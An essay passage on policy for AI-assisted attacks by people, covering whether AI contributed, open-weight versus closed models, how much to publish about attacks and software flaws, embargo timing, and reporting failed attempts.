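When an attack involved AI, investigators need to know whether the AI made a difference and which kind of model it was. A company can ban the user of a closed model and improve its safeguards within days, but with an open-weight model, only defences outside the model are left. The next attacker may also be in another country. In a collection of essays for Brookings, American and Chinese experts have discussed whether their governments could cooperate against AI misuse by non-state actors.

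### How much to publish

Possible victims can learn of a threat from a public report of an attack, but other attackers can also learn that the method worked. If attackers mainly need access to a method, the technical detail in the report is the dangerous part, but if they mainly need proof that it works, news of a success could be enough. Exaggerated warnings also carry a risk, as Zawahiri's memo showed.

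AI has made small hints about undisclosed software flaws more useful. The researchers who found the PHP flaw in October 2026 planned to distribute the fix before announcing the problem. Dan Lorenc's company received advance notice that something was coming in PHP, and he wrote that his team found the flaw independently that night. He later decided to ship the repaired software early, and the embargo broke more than six hours ahead of schedule. Skilled attackers could presumably work from a hint just as fast. Epoch AI's Firefox exploits, which began from published fixes, suggest the same. Long periods of partial secrecy therefore protect users less than they used to, and it is better to tell a few defenders, finish the repair quickly and then tell everyone.

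Keeping the details of common crimes secret achieves little, because criminals already know that the methods work and the victims often don't. For a rare attack that could kill many people, a company could publish that it happened, what harm it caused and whether AI contributed, but share the method only with governments and with other developers, who need it to test their own models. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments set up ways to share information with the largest developers. But companies could also use secrecy to hide their mistakes, so somebody independent should be able to read the full record.

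Companies and governments should report failed attacks as readily as successful ones, again without the method. If would-be attackers hear only about the attacks that worked, they will overestimate their own chances. Without data on failures, researchers also can't estimate whether the success rate is closer to 5 per cent or 20.
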